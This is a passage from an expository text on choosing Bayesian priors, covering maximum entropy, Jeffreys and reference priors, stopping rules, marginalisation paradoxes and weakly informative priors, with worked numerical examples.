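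Jaynes welcomed the extreme behaviour of the Haldane prior. If a chemist finds an unlabelled jar and a small sample of its contents dissolves in water, we conclude at once that the rest will dissolve too. The uniform prior gives the next sample only a 2/3 probability of dissolving. He thought the uniform prior suits someone who already knows both outcomes are possible, since the Haldane prior becomes uniform after one success and one failure.

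The example is convincing only because we know that samples of one compound nearly always behave alike. Jaynes also derived his prior from a crowd's opinions about a single trial, then used it to describe one statistician's beliefs about a long-run chance. Nothing in the derivation requires a statistician's uncertainty about a coin to be distributed like the opinions of a crowd.

A problem can also have too many symmetries. Norton considers a number x that we know only to lie between 0 and 1. We could describe it instead by 1 − x, or by y = 1 − √(2x − x²). Each also runs from 0 to 1, and applying either change twice returns the original number, so the old and new descriptions are as symmetric as the two ratios of wine and water.

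The first change turns values below 0.2 into values above 0.8, and the second turns the same values into values above 0.4. A prior that is unchanged by both must give the same probability to "below 0.2", "above 0.8" and "above 0.4", so it gives no probability to the values between 0.4 and 0.8. Repeating the argument with 0.5 in place of 0.2 rules out the values between 0.134 and 0.5. Continuing in this way rules out every value, so no prior is unchanged by both changes.

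Dismissing the second change as contrived requires claiming to know that x is the better description. Norton reports that Jaynes admitted in 1973 that problems such as wine and water may be "overdetermined", with too many changes for any prior to stay the same under all of them. Jaynes had also argued in the 1968 paper that "complete ignorance" is too vague to define a problem until someone specifies the changes. Norton calls this circular, because it dismisses exactly the cases that the method can't handle. It is still useful advice for choosing a prior, because a person who can name the changes and say why they make no difference has stated knowledge that others can check. In *Ignorance priors and transformation groups*, a chapter of his 2003 textbook, Jaynes still described translating prior information into a prior as an unfinished half of probability theory.

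### Maximum entropy

Often we know a little more than the list of possibilities. Suppose that a die's average over a great many throws is 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. Many priors for the next throw have this mean. Jaynes recommended the one with the greatest *entropy*:

H = −Σ p × log p

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and it is greatest when all outcomes are equally probable.

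For the die, the solution makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the one below it:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Jaynes supported the choice by counting sequences of throws. Among long sequences with an average of 4.5, the overwhelming majority have frequencies very close to these. But this supports the choice only if the sequences are equally probable, which is itself an assumption. A die loaded to show only 4 and 5 could also average 4.5.

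Jaynes therefore did not promise that the predicted frequencies would appear. He said that if they persistently failed to appear, some constraint was missing from the calculation. His example was the failure of classical physics around 1900 to predict the heat capacities of materials. The missing constraint turned out to be that atoms can have only certain energies.

The method can use only what Jaynes called *testable* information, meaning information that lets us check whether any proposed prior agrees with it. An average of 4.5 is testable in this sense. A report that a wise man was pleased to hear that a quantity might exceed 100 may be relevant, but it is not testable.

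Jaynes thought maximum entropy might be the final solution for discrete lists. Without constraints, however, it gives the uniform prior, so the result still depends on the choice of list.

For a continuous quantity, the natural guess is to replace the sum with an integral, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx. The result then depends on the parameter. If we know only that a square's side is between 0 and 1 metre, maximising this integral makes the side uniform if we work with sides, and the area uniform if we work with areas. By taking the limit of finer and finer discrete lists, Jaynes obtained a different formula:

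H = −∫ p(x) × log( p(x) / m(x) ) dx

Here m(x) is a background measure, which describes how densely the points of the discrete lists were packed around x. A change of variable multiplies p and m by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same and the answer no longer depends on the choice of parameter.

If we know only the range of x, the entropy is greatest when p is proportional to the background measure m. So m is already the prior for complete ignorance, which is what we wanted the method to find. Jaynes said so and used transformation groups to supply m. For a continuous quantity, maximum entropy can adjust an ignorance prior to fit an average, but it cannot provide that prior.

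### Fisher information and the Jeffreys prior

Jeffreys's rule starts from the likelihood. If a small change in θ greatly changes the probabilities of the possible data, the experiment can distinguish nearby values of θ well. *Fisher information*, I(θ), measures this. For each possible result, take the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ and square it, then average the squares over the results, weighting each by its probability under θ:

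I(θ) = average of (d log P(D | θ) / dθ)²

For one toss of a coin, the calculation is short.

1. Heads has probability θ, and the slope of log θ is 1/θ. Its contribution is θ × 1/θ² = 1/θ.
2. Tails has probability 1 − θ, and the slope of log(1 − θ) is −1/(1 − θ). Its contribution is 1/(1 − θ).
3. The sum is 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)).

Independent tosses add their information, so n tosses have n times as much. The *Jeffreys prior* is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. For a fixed number of tosses it is proportional to

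θ^(−1/2) × (1 − θ)^(−1/2)

which is Beta(1/2, 1/2). The factor of √n disappears when we rescale the density to have area 1.

Jeffreys's rule makes the prior density proportional to √I(θ). When I is calculated for all n tosses, 1/√I(θ) is the standard error of the observed fraction of heads, which indicates how finely the experiment can distinguish values of θ. The prior is therefore uniform when differences in θ are measured in standard errors. With a hundred tosses, the standard error is 0.05 when θ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when θ is 0.01, so the rule gives about the same probability to a range 0.05 wide near 0.5 as to a range 0.01 wide near 0.01.

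The rule gives the same prior in every parametrisation. Let φ be any smooth reparametrisation of θ that always rises or always falls.

1. By the chain rule, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to φ is its slope with respect to θ, times dθ/dφ.
2. Squaring and averaging gives I(φ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)².
3. Taking square roots gives √I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|.

The last line is the change-of-variable rule, so applying Jeffreys's rule to φ directly gives the same density as applying it to θ and then converting. A uniform prior on the chance of heads gives heads a probability of 1/2, but a uniform prior on the chance of two heads gives heads a probability of 2/3. Under Jeffreys's rule, heads has probability 1/2 and two heads has probability 3/8, whichever of the two chances we start with.

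Jeffreys's rule solves the problem of reparametrisation, but other invariant rules exist. Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, derives a different invariant prior by maximising a particular measure of distance between prior and posterior. Ghosh also reports that Jeffreys's rule is optimal by many standards for a single parameter but has problems in models with several.

Invariance doesn't make the prior a plausible opinion about coins, either. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, note that Beta(1/2, 1/2) makes a chance of heads within 0.01 of 0 or 1 about ten times as probable as one between 0.49 and 0.51. Someone who believed this should accept a bet that pays 11 cents in the first case and costs a dollar in the second. They asked several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior in tests whether they would take the bet, and most refused.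 De Heide and Grünwald conclude that such priors are tools at least as much as beliefs, and that they should come with instructions about which inferences they suit.

### The prior depends on the planned experiment

Fisher information is an average over all the results the experiment could have produced, so it depends on how the experiment was planned. Suppose two experimenters see the same sequence of 12 coin tosses, with 3 heads, the last of them on the final toss. One had planned to toss the coin 12 times, and the other had planned to stop at the third head.

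Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, give the formula for plans like the second: the information is the average number of tosses times the information in one toss. It takes 3/θ tosses on average to get three heads, for example twelve if θ is 1/4. The Jeffreys prior for the second plan is therefore proportional to

√(3/θ) × 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which is proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ))

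This is improper, but it becomes a proper posterior once the three heads have appeared.

| | 12 tosses planned | Stop at the third head |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 3 heads in 12 tosses | 220 × θ³(1 − θ)⁹ | 55 × θ³(1 − θ)⁹ |
| Posterior mean from a uniform prior | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Posterior from the Jeffreys prior | Beta(3.5, 9.5) | Beta(3, 9.5) |
| Its mean | 0.269 | 0.24 |

The first row has 220 because three heads can fall in any three of twelve places. Under the second plan the last toss has to be a head, so the other two heads can fall in any two of the first eleven places, which gives 55 arrangements. These constants cancel in Bayes' rule, so anyone who uses the same prior for both plans, such as the uniform prior here, gets the same posterior. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces the idea that conclusions should not depend on the stopping rule to the statistician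 George Barnard in the late 1940s.

The *likelihood principle* is broader and requires that two results with proportional likelihoods count as the same evidence about θ. Jeffreys's rule violates it because the prior changes with the plan. *The likelihood principle and reference priors*, a textbook chapter, objects that the analysis then depends on the experimenter's intentions. If we find the twelve results in a notebook and nobody remembers the plan, Jeffreys's rule can't give us a posterior.

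Defenders of the rule deny that this is a fault. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) quotes the statisticians George Box and George Tiao, who found the dependence on the plan "much less surprising than the claim that they ought to agree". It also cites the view of Andrew Gelman and colleagues that the observed data should include information on how they arose. This is clearly right in some cases. If you are counting lions at a watering hole and stop because they chase you away, your reason for stopping is evidence about how many there are. The likelihood principle can take account of that evidence, because the number of lions affects the probability that you stop, and that probability is part of the likelihood. With the coin, whether you stop under either plan depends on θ only through the tosses, which everyone has seen, so the choice of plan adds no evidence about θ.

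The plan might also reflect what the experimenter expected. Someone who plans to toss until the third head presumably doesn't think heads are extremely rare. Yet Jeffreys's rule moves the prior in the opposite direction, towards small values of θ, because a coin that rarely lands heads would make the experiment long and informative.

A better defence is that the prior is meant to perform well in repeated use. Many objective Bayesians want their 95% intervals to contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions of the experiment. Each repetition follows the experiment's plan, so a prior chosen for this purpose may reasonably depend on that plan. Sun and Berger describe certain sequential experiments in which the prior from a generalisation of Jeffreys's rule has this property in large samples. On this defence, the prior is part of the design of a procedure and does not describe what anyone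 knew about the coin.

For a single estimate, the difference between 0.269 and 0.24 is only about a quarter of the posterior standard deviation, and it shrinks as the number of heads grows. Other stopping plans can cause more trouble. De Heide and Grünwald note that the Jeffreys prior also becomes improper if the plan is to stop after three heads in a row.

### Evidence in a different order

In 1979 Teddy Seidenfeld argued that both invariance rules and maximum entropy conflict with *conditioning*, the use of Bayes' rule to learn from evidence. When we condition on two pieces of evidence, their order makes no difference, because we multiply by the same likelihoods either way, but the order can matter if the prior depends on the experiment.

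Suppose we run both plans on one coin, as two separate experiments, and each produces 3 heads in 12 tosses. If the fixed plan comes first, we start from Beta(1/2, 1/2), and after all 24 tosses the posterior is Beta(6.5, 18.5), with a mean of 0.26. If the other plan comes first, the posterior is Beta(6, 18.5), with a mean of 0.245. Applying Jeffreys's rule once to the two plans together gives a third mean, about 0.252, from the same data.

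A defender can insist on the last calculation, which applies the rule only once, to the whole programme of research. The answers are then consistent, but a scientist who has finished the first experiment cannot draw any conclusion from it without knowing whether there will be a second, because a decision to fund more tosses would change the conclusion from the first twelve.

Podobnik and Živko (2005), in *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions*, replace the prior with a "consistency factor", which need not be a probability distribution, and require separate pieces of evidence to give the same result in any order. Their requirements fix the factor uniquely for problems that can be reduced to a location parameter, but not for counts, including heads and tails. For counts, they advise collecting enough data for the count to behave like a continuous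 measurement and, until then, perhaps not putting numbers on the conclusion. Their approach answers Seidenfeld's objection, but it leaves us without a prior for the coin when there are few tosses.

The die example shows the conflict with maximum entropy. Before hearing anything about the die's long-run average, a person using maximum entropy gives a six a probability of 1/6. They think the average is equally likely to be 2.5 or 4.5, and they plan to use maximum entropy again when they hear which it is. They will then give a six a probability of 0.054 if the average is 2.5, or 0.347 if it is 4.5. If they are to reach these probabilities by conditioning on the average, their present probability of a six must be the mean of the two, which is 0.20 rather than 1/6.

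For any average except 3.5, maximum entropy gives the faces 1 and 6 a combined probability above 1/3. The person's present probabilities can therefore match their plans only if they are already certain that the average is 3.5, in which case hearing it would teach them nothing.

One answer is that a statement like "the long-run average is 4.5" restricts which distributions we may use, so we don't condition on it. We can condition on "the next throw is even", because it is a proposition about the throw, and maximum entropy and Bayes' rule then both give 2, 4 and 6 a probability of 1/3 each. Jaynes described a similar distinction, using maximum entropy to turn background information into a prior and Bayes' rule to update that prior when data arrive.

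This avoids the contradiction as long as everyone knows which information is background. But the person in the example had opinions about the average before hearing it, so they could also have treated it as an unknown quantity with its own prior. Conditioning on the announcement would then give probabilities that depend on that prior and might not match the table for the die. Maximum entropy has no rule for deciding which treatment is correct.

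## Choosing a prior for one quantity of interest: Bernardo's reference priors

Jaynes and Jeffreys both looked for a rule that would supply one prior for a whole problem. But when a problem has several unknowns, a prior that hardly affects the answer to one question can determine the answer to another before any data arrive. In *reference analysis*, which José Bernardo introduced in 1979, the user therefore starts by naming a *quantity of interest*, then looks for the prior under which the data are expected to add the most information about it.

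### A hundred means and the sum of their squares

Suppose we measure a hundred unrelated quantities once each, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. If we put a flat prior on all the true values, we get an uncontroversial posterior for each one, a normal distribution centred on its measurement with a standard deviation of 1.

Now suppose we want the sum of the squares of the true values, which happens to be 100.

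1. Each error has an average square of 1, so the squared measurements add up to about 100 + 100 = 200.
2. Under the flat prior, a true value with measurement x has posterior mean x and variance 1, so its square has posterior mean x² + 1.
3. Adding these up gives a posterior mean of about 200 + 100 = 300 for the sum of squares.

The errors inflate the sum of squares by 100, and the flat prior adds another 100 when we should be subtracting 100. The posterior mean is therefore 200 too high, which is more than six times the posterior standard deviation of about 32.

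The example comes from the statistician Charles Stein in 1959. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, point out that measuring more quantities does not help. The estimated average of their squares stays too high by 2, while the posterior narrows around the wrong value.

This happens because the combinations of true values whose squares sum to less than θ form a hundred-dimensional ball of radius √θ, whose volume is proportional to θ⁵⁰. A flat prior therefore makes a sum below 200 about 10¹⁵ times as probable as a sum below 100. Making the prior proper hardly changes the answer, which falls only from 300 to 299.5 if each true value has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1,000.

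### The marginalisation paradoxes

In the early 1970s, the statisticians Mervyn Stone, Philip Dawid and James Zidek found another way a standard prior can fail. Suppose some measurements come from a normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation σ are both unknown. The conventional prior, which is proportional to 1/σ, works well for either μ or σ, but it fails for the *standardised mean*, φ = μ/σ, which is the mean measured in standard deviations.

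Let t be the sum of the measurements divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. Under the conventional prior, the posterior for φ depends on the measurements only through t, and the distribution of t depends only on φ. So a colleague who knows t but not the measurements should be able to get the same posterior by starting from some prior for φ and applying Bayes' rule to t. Stone and Dawid proved that no prior for φ gives that posterior.

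Two measurements are enough to show the conflict. If they are 3 and 0, then t = 1, and to match the full analysis the colleague would need a prior that makes φ = −1 about two and a half times as probable as φ = 1. If they are −3 and 0, then t = −1, and the colleague would need a prior that favors φ = 1 by the same factor. No prior can do both, because a prior cannot depend on the data.

Stone, Dawid and Zidek soon found that such *marginalisation paradoxes* were common in problems with several parameters. Bernardo, in his dialogue with Irony and Singpurwalla, took them as proof that we can agree on a standard prior only for each quantity of interest, not for a whole model. A proper prior avoids the paradox for a different reason, which Dawid explained in a comment on the dialogue. Under a proper prior, the posterior for φ depends on more than t, so the colleague has no reason to expect agreement.

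### Measuring what the data can add

Bernardo's method starts from a measure of information. For each possible result of an experiment, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior. The *expected information* is the average of

log( posterior density of θ / prior density of θ )

over all values of θ and all results, weighted by their probabilities under the prior and the model. It is zero if the experiment can teach us nothing, and small if the prior is already nearly certain.

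For one toss of a coin, the prior that maximises the expected information gives probability 1/2 to "always heads" and 1/2 to "always tails", and so excludes every other bias. A single toss then settles which of the two is true and provides one bit of information, against 0.28 bits under the uniform prior. Berger, Bernardo and Sun note in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism* that the maximum typically falls on a prior of this kind, which puts all its probability on a few separate values and changes with the sample size.

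Bernardo instead imagined repeating the whole experiment k times and letting k grow without limit. Unlimited repetition would reveal θ exactly, so the expected information from the repetitions approaches everything that the prior leaves unknown about θ. Bernardo called this the *missing information*, and the *reference prior* is the prior that maximises it.

For a continuous parameter, the missing information is infinite, because stating a real number exactly takes infinitely many digits. We can still compare priors. Suppose the posterior becomes normal as data accumulate, and let I(θ) be the Fisher information from one run of the experiment.

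1. After k repetitions, the posterior is approximately normal around the true θ, with a standard deviation of 1/√(k × I(θ)).
2. Its log density at the true value is then, on average, ½ log(k/2πe) + log √I(θ).
3. Subtracting the log of the prior density p(θ) and averaging over θ gives the expected information:

½ log(k/2πe) + average of log( √I(θ) / p(θ) )

The first term grows with k but is the same for every prior, so only the second affects the comparison. The second term is largest when p(θ) is proportional to √I(θ), which is the Jeffreys prior. For regular problems with one parameter, Bernardo's method therefore gives a new argument for Jeffreys's rule.

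For the coin, the uniform prior falls 0.21 bits short of the maximum expected information. After 1,000 tosses, the expected information is about 4.6 bits under the Jeffreys prior and 4.4 under the uniform prior, so the Jeffreys prior is clearly better by this criterion, but not by much.

Reference analysis also covers problems in which Jeffreys's rule fails. Suppose every measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown limit θ. The Fisher information is undefined because the range of possible data changes with θ, but the reference prior exists and is proportional to 1/θ. With this prior, if the largest of ten measurements is 100, we can be 95% sure that θ is below 135. Upper bounds calculated this way are above the true θ in exactly 95% of repeated samples.

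The statistician Jayanta Ghosh, another commentator on the dialogue, admired the results but found the criterion somewhat mysterious. The criterion compares the prior with the posterior after endless repetition of the experiment, when the posterior is almost a single point. Ghosh said this was like comparing an elephant with a mouse. He also said that nobody had a general explanation of why the resulting posteriors behaved so well in the examples.

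### Dealing with the other parameters

Most problems have further unknowns that matter only because they affect the data. Statisticians call these *nuisance parameters*. For a quantity of interest θ and one nuisance parameter λ, Bernardo's procedure is:

1. Hold θ fixed and find the reference prior for λ.
2. Average the likelihood over that prior, which leaves a model with θ as the only unknown.
3. Find the reference prior for θ in this reduced model.

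The joint prior is the product of the two. If the first prior is improper, the statistician does the calculation on a bounded range of values and then lets the range grow. Bernardo conceded in the dialogue that the result can depend on how the range grows. With more than one nuisance parameter, the statistician removes them one at a time, starting with the least important. The order can affect the answer, though Bernardo reported that it seldom does.

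Maximising the missing information about all the parameters together often leads to Jeffreys's general rule for several parameters, which works badly. For normal data with unknown mean and standard deviation, that rule gives a prior proportional to 1/σ² and treats the spread as if the mean were known. With two measurements, its 95% interval for the mean is only about a quarter as wide as the standard one. Jeffreys rejected this result, and Berger and colleagues know of no problem with several parameters in which anyone has shown his general rule to be satisfactory. Taking the parameters in order instead gives the conventional prior, 1/σ, whether the quantity of interest is the mean or the standard deviation.

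The procedure also fixes the two failures described above. For the sum of squares θ, *Reference Analysis* gives a posterior proportional to 1/√θ times the likelihood based on the squared measurements. In the example, this posterior is centred near 100 instead of 300. For the standardised mean, the reference posterior is (1 + φ²/2)^(−1/2) times the likelihood based on t, so the colleague who knows only t can reproduce it. Dawid pointed out that nobody had proved that reference analysis always avoids the paradoxes. Bernardo agreed, but replied that nobody had found an exception in 25 years.

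Frame's team also let the prior depend on the question, advising a uniform prior on whatever quantity a climate study sets out to estimate. Their advice gives different answers for climate sensitivity and for feedback, although each determines the other. Reference analysis gives the same answer for both, because its results don't change under one-to-one transformations of the quantity of interest. With normal errors on the feedback, the reference prior is uniform on the feedback, and the 95% upper limit for sensitivity in the earlier example is 3.2 degrees whichever of the two we ask about. This settles the choice of scale, but it doesn't show that 3.2 degrees is a good estimate of the limit.

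### How many categories?

Classifying objects combines the difficulty in Shafer's example with that of the coin, because an observer must choose both a list of categories and a prior for their unknown proportions. If the observer lists m categories and has seen n objects, x of them black, a uniform prior over all sets of proportions gives the next object a probability of (x + 1)/(n + m) of being black. Jeffreys's general rule gives (x + 1/2)/(n + m/2). Both probabilities depend on m, even if the extra categories only divide up objects that aren't black.

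For the reference prior, the proportion of black objects, θ, is the quantity of interest, and the nuisance parameters are the shares of the remaining colours. Once we average over those shares, only "black" and "not black" are left, as with heads and tails. The prior for θ is therefore Beta(1/2, 1/2), and the posterior is

Beta(x + 1/2, n − x + 1/2)

with a mean of (x + 1/2)/(n + 1). The number of categories has disappeared. After ten black objects in a row, the probabilities that the next is black are:

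| Categories listed | Uniform prior | Jeffreys's general rule | Reference prior for "black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The reference column doesn't change when we split the other colours, and it wouldn't change if we described θ by its square or its log-odds. So for the proportion in a single category, reference analysis passes both checks that the uniform prior failed.

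A different question about the same data needs a different prior. In an electoral survey, the quantity of interest might be the ratio of party A's support to party B's. If 55 people choose A and 45 choose B, the reference posterior gives a probability of 0.841 that A is ahead, regardless of how many respondents chose neither. If 550 choose A and 450 choose B, the probability is 0.999.

However, the answers to separate questions can be inconsistent. Berger and colleagues consider three observations with 1,000 possible categories, where two fall in one category and one in another. If we make each category's proportion the quantity of interest in turn, the posterior means are 0.625 for the category with two observations, 0.375 for the category with one, and 0.125 for each of the 998 empty ones. These add up to nearly 126, although the proportions must add up to 1. Each mean comes from a different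 prior, so together they can't represent a single state of belief.

### One prior for several questions

To avoid this, Berger and colleagues look for an *overall prior*, a single prior whose answers are as close as possible, on average, to the separate reference answers. For *m* categories, they consider priors that act like some number *a* of imaginary observations in each category. The uniform prior has *a* = 1, and Jeffreys's general rule has *a* = 1/2. They found the best value to be about 0.8/*m*, which they round to 1/*m*, so that the imaginary observations add up to one.

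In the example with 1,000 categories, the two with data then get about 0.5 and 0.25, and each empty one gets 1/4,000. Under Jeffreys's general rule, the two categories with data get only 0.008 combined. Another of their methods treats a as unknown and gives it its own reference prior.

The overall prior reduces the dependence on the list of categories but does not remove it. After ten black objects, the probability that the next is black is 0.95 with two categories and 0.91 with a thousand. Before any data, the probability is 1/m with m categories, as under the uniform prior.

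The overall prior also expresses an opinion about how the categories are populated. When there are many, it gives a probability only slightly above 1/2 that the first two objects belong to the same one. Applied to birthdays, it would give an even chance that the first two people we meet share theirs, where the uniform prior gives about 1 in 180. (Peter Walley's model for categories uses a whole set of priors instead of choosing one.)

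Its designers write in *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) that an overall prior can probably never be optimal for everything, and that being reasonable for every quantity of interest may be the most one can ask. *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) objects that a prior chosen to match certain reference answers still depends on which quantities someone listed, and so is not really "overall".

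### Shafer's example again

Reference analysis does not solve Shafer's problem. When there are finitely many hypotheses and the data can distinguish them, repeating the experiment forever would reveal the true one. The missing information is therefore the entropy of the prior, whatever the experiment, so the reference prior is the maximum-entropy prior, which is uniform over the listed hypotheses.

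The question we ask now determines which list we use. The probability of life is 1/3 if we ask which of Shafer's three hypotheses is true, 1/2 if we ask whether there is life around Sirius, and 1/4 if we ask whether there are planets. Reference analysis therefore matches each of the three coherent priors we compared earlier to a question, although the evidence is the same for all three.

The answers to two of these questions also conflict. Life gets probability 1/2 when we ask about life, and so do planets when we ask about planets. Since life needs a planet, anyone who accepts both answers must give zero probability to planets without life.

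Bernardo regarded the dependence on the question as a strength and illustrated it with a problem that someone put to him in the Galápagos Islands in the 1980s. Zoologists examine 225 turtles on an island, and all of them have a certain feature. How probable is it that every turtle on the island has it? Suppose there are 10,000. If the quantity of interest is the number of turtles with the feature, each number from 0 to 10,000 has the same prior probability, and the probability that all of them have it is 226/10,001, or 2.3%, after the 225 are examined. If the quantity of interest is whether all of them have it, the prior probability that they do is 1/2, and the examination raises it to 99.6%. Bernardo thought the second figure was much closer to what zoologists would believe.

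He is probably right about the zoologists. But suppose we ask instead whether *exactly one* turtle lacks the feature. That hypothesis gets a prior of 1/2, and its posterior is also 99.6%. We take the first question more seriously because we know that members of an isolated population often share a trait, and only that knowledge makes its prior of 1/2 reasonable. We know of no similar reason to expect exactly one exception.

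Lists of numbers have more structure than Shafer's list, and statisticians have used that structure to get non-uniform priors. *Reference Analysis* describes a software-testing model in which the unknown is the number of bugs, N, which can be any positive whole number. Very large values of N all fit the data about equally well, so several vague-looking priors lead to posteriors that practically ignore the data. If we let N take fractional values as well, we can calculate its Fisher information and get a reference prior proportional to 1/(N(N + 1)), under which the data do affect the posterior.

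Similarly, *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* describes treating unknown counts in a finite population as the product of unknown proportions. These methods need a scale on which neighbouring values give similar data, but "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets" do not lie on one.

### What the reference prior is for

Bernardo told Irony and Singpurwalla that a reference prior makes precise the kind of prior knowledge that would let the data dominate, for one model and one question. He did not claim that it describes ignorance. *Reference Analysis* presents these priors as conventions for scientific communication and compares them to a jury, whose members are chosen for having no connection with the case, so that the testimony will outweigh whatever they believed beforehand. Berger and colleagues think attempts to define "objective" formally are generally misguided,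 and would settle for priors that statisticians agree to use because they perform well.

*Subjectivists*, who hold that a prior should state what a particular person believes, object that a reference prior depends on the kind of data to be collected. Dennis Lindley imagined two statisticians who have the same question and the same knowledge but are about to analyse different kinds of data. Reference analysis will usually give them different priors, although they agree about everything that a prior is supposed to express. He also complained that nobody's beliefs take the form of an improper prior, and that a default prior ignores what scientists have learned from earlier experiments.

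Dawid's objection was about consistency. In the example of the hundred means, the flat prior, which is the reference prior for any one of the means, gives a posterior probability of less than 1 in 1,000 that the sum of squares is below 200. The reference prior for the sum of squares gives the same statement a probability of more than 99%. Dawid asked which figure we should use, and whether the probability would suddenly jump if we altered the boundary slightly, so that the statement no longer concerned exactly the sum of squares.

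Bernardo replied that reference priors answer a "what if" question: what could we conclude about this quantity if the data dominated our prior knowledge? Changing the quantity or the experiment changes the question, so the answer may change too. He granted that the objection would be devastating if reference priors described one person's beliefs. An analyst who has a personal prior can compare its posterior with the reference posterior to see how much of the conclusion came from their own opinions.

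This is a good defence of reporting a reference posterior alongside other results, but it helps less when someone has to act. For the engineer who has seen ten pump trials without a failure, the reference prior gives a 4.5% probability of failure and the uniform prior gives 8.3%. To decide whether to install the pump, she needs to know which figure fits what she knows about pumps, and she cannot learn that from a "what if". Bernardo accepted that a decision requires one prior, which should reflect the decision-maker's knowledge. He recommended using reference priors for several quantities to find out what that prior implies about each.

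Bernardo and Lindley differed mainly about what people can do in practice. Bernardo thought it next to impossible to state a reliable personal prior for a model with many parameters, and feared that a prior chosen for convenience would overwhelm the data without anyone noticing. Lindley allowed that reference priors might be a sensible stopgap until statisticians had better ways of eliciting personal priors, but he would rather have funded research into those methods.

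Reference analysis can also use knowledge that everyone accepts, by maximising the missing information only among priors consistent with that knowledge. For example, if all we know about a location parameter is its prior mean and variance, the reference prior is a normal distribution with that mean and variance.

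## Stating an informative prior and testing what it implies

Dennis Lindley and other subjectivists wanted a prior to represent what the analyst believes. Kass and Wasserman point out that a subjectivist therefore has no pressing need for a way to express ignorance. Equal probabilities are one opinion among others and need no more or less justification than unequal ones.

D'Agostini (1998), in *Jeffreys Priors versus Experienced Physicist Priors*, argued that people who measure things already know a lot about their errors. Suppose you measure the length of a page twice, and the results differ by 0.3 mm. Under the conventional prior 1/σ for an unknown mean and standard deviation, the 99.9% interval for the length extends about 9.5 cm on either side of the average. D'Agostini wrote that any carpenter would laugh at this. The interval is so wide because the prior gives appreciable weight to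 the possibility that a ruler is typically wrong by a metre.

For a measurement whose typical error is around 1 mm, D'Agostini suggested a prior that gives 95% probability to typical errors between 0.5 and 2.2 mm. The 99.9% interval then extends only about 3.5 mm on either side. A carpenter with this prior could also state an interval after a single measurement, when the conventional prior still gives an improper posterior.

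### Priors as conventions

Harold Jeffreys eventually defended formal rules without claiming that they capture ignorance. In 1931 he held that a proposition has exactly one probability on given data, and that anyone who assigns another is wrong. By 1955 he accepted that several methods might be equally good, and that scientists could then choose one by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. He asked "who needs a definition?" when the statistician Leonard Savage remarked that nobody had defined "know nothing" precisely.

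Kass and Wasserman compare a prior of this kind to the default setting in a computer program, which we use when we can't work out anything better. A prior chosen by convention isn't meant to express ignorance, so the paradoxes don't refute it. But the choice of a default prior matters more than the choice between metres and feet, because it can change whether an engineer installs a pump.

Kass and Wasserman would use default priors mainly with large samples, where the reasonable ones nearly agree. They think it dangerous to trust any default when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters, which is also when people most want one.

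### Weakly informative priors

A *weakly informative prior* uses knowledge that holds for a broad class of problems, without trying to include everything known about the particular case. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) illustrates the idea with a published claim that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the share of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive respondents than among the other respondents' children, with a standard error of 3.3 points.

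About 48.5% of babies are girls. This share differs by only about half a point between black and white Americans, and by no more than that between younger and older mothers or between seasons. Gelman and colleagues compared a uniform prior on the difference with two normal priors centred on zero. The last two columns follow from their figures:

| Prior for the difference | Estimate, in points | Probability of more girls | Probability of a difference above 1 point |
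|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8 | 99% | 98% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 points | 0.2 | 64% | 5% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 points | 0.007 | 53% | under 0.1% |

Changing the parameter would not fix the problem with the uniform prior. The chances involved are all near 1/2, so a prior uniform on the log-odds gives almost the same answer. The problem arises because any flat prior treats a difference of 20 points as no less plausible than one of 0.2 points. If real differences of 5 points or more were common, 3,000 people would be a large sample and the flat prior would hardly distort the answer.

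Advice to practitioners has moved in this direction. *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book* (2026), a blog post about a new textbook, lists a fuller use of informative priors among the book's main changes from its 1995 predecessor. It cites the replication crisis as one reason. Many published findings failed to recur when other researchers repeated the studies, which suggested that prior information is often about as informative as the data from an experiment. If so, an analyst who uses a flat prior discards roughly half of the available information.

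### Simulating data from the prior

People usually know about things they can observe, such as incomes or illnesses, but a prior describes parameters. *PriorWeaver* (2025), which presents a tool for building priors from imaginary data sets, identifies this mismatch as the reason it is hard to tell whether a prior matches an analyst's knowledge. *Prior predictive simulation* gets around the problem by turning the prior into imaginary data. The full procedure is:

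1. Write down the quantities that a reader would care about, and which values would be surprising.
2. Draw parameters at random from the prior. For each draw, calculate those quantities and simulate a data set.
3. Look for near-certainty about anything you don't know, and for impossible results such as negative incomes.
4. Revise the prior, or the model, and simulate again.
5. Analyse the real data under several priors that pass, and report all the results.

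Suppose we want to know how the chance of heart disease depends on age. A logistic regression sets the log-odds equal to α + β × age. Seaman and colleagues gave both coefficients a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 25, on the grounds that they had no information about them. *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors* (Kamary and Robert, 2014) reports that most curves simulated from this prior are flat lines at 0 or 1.

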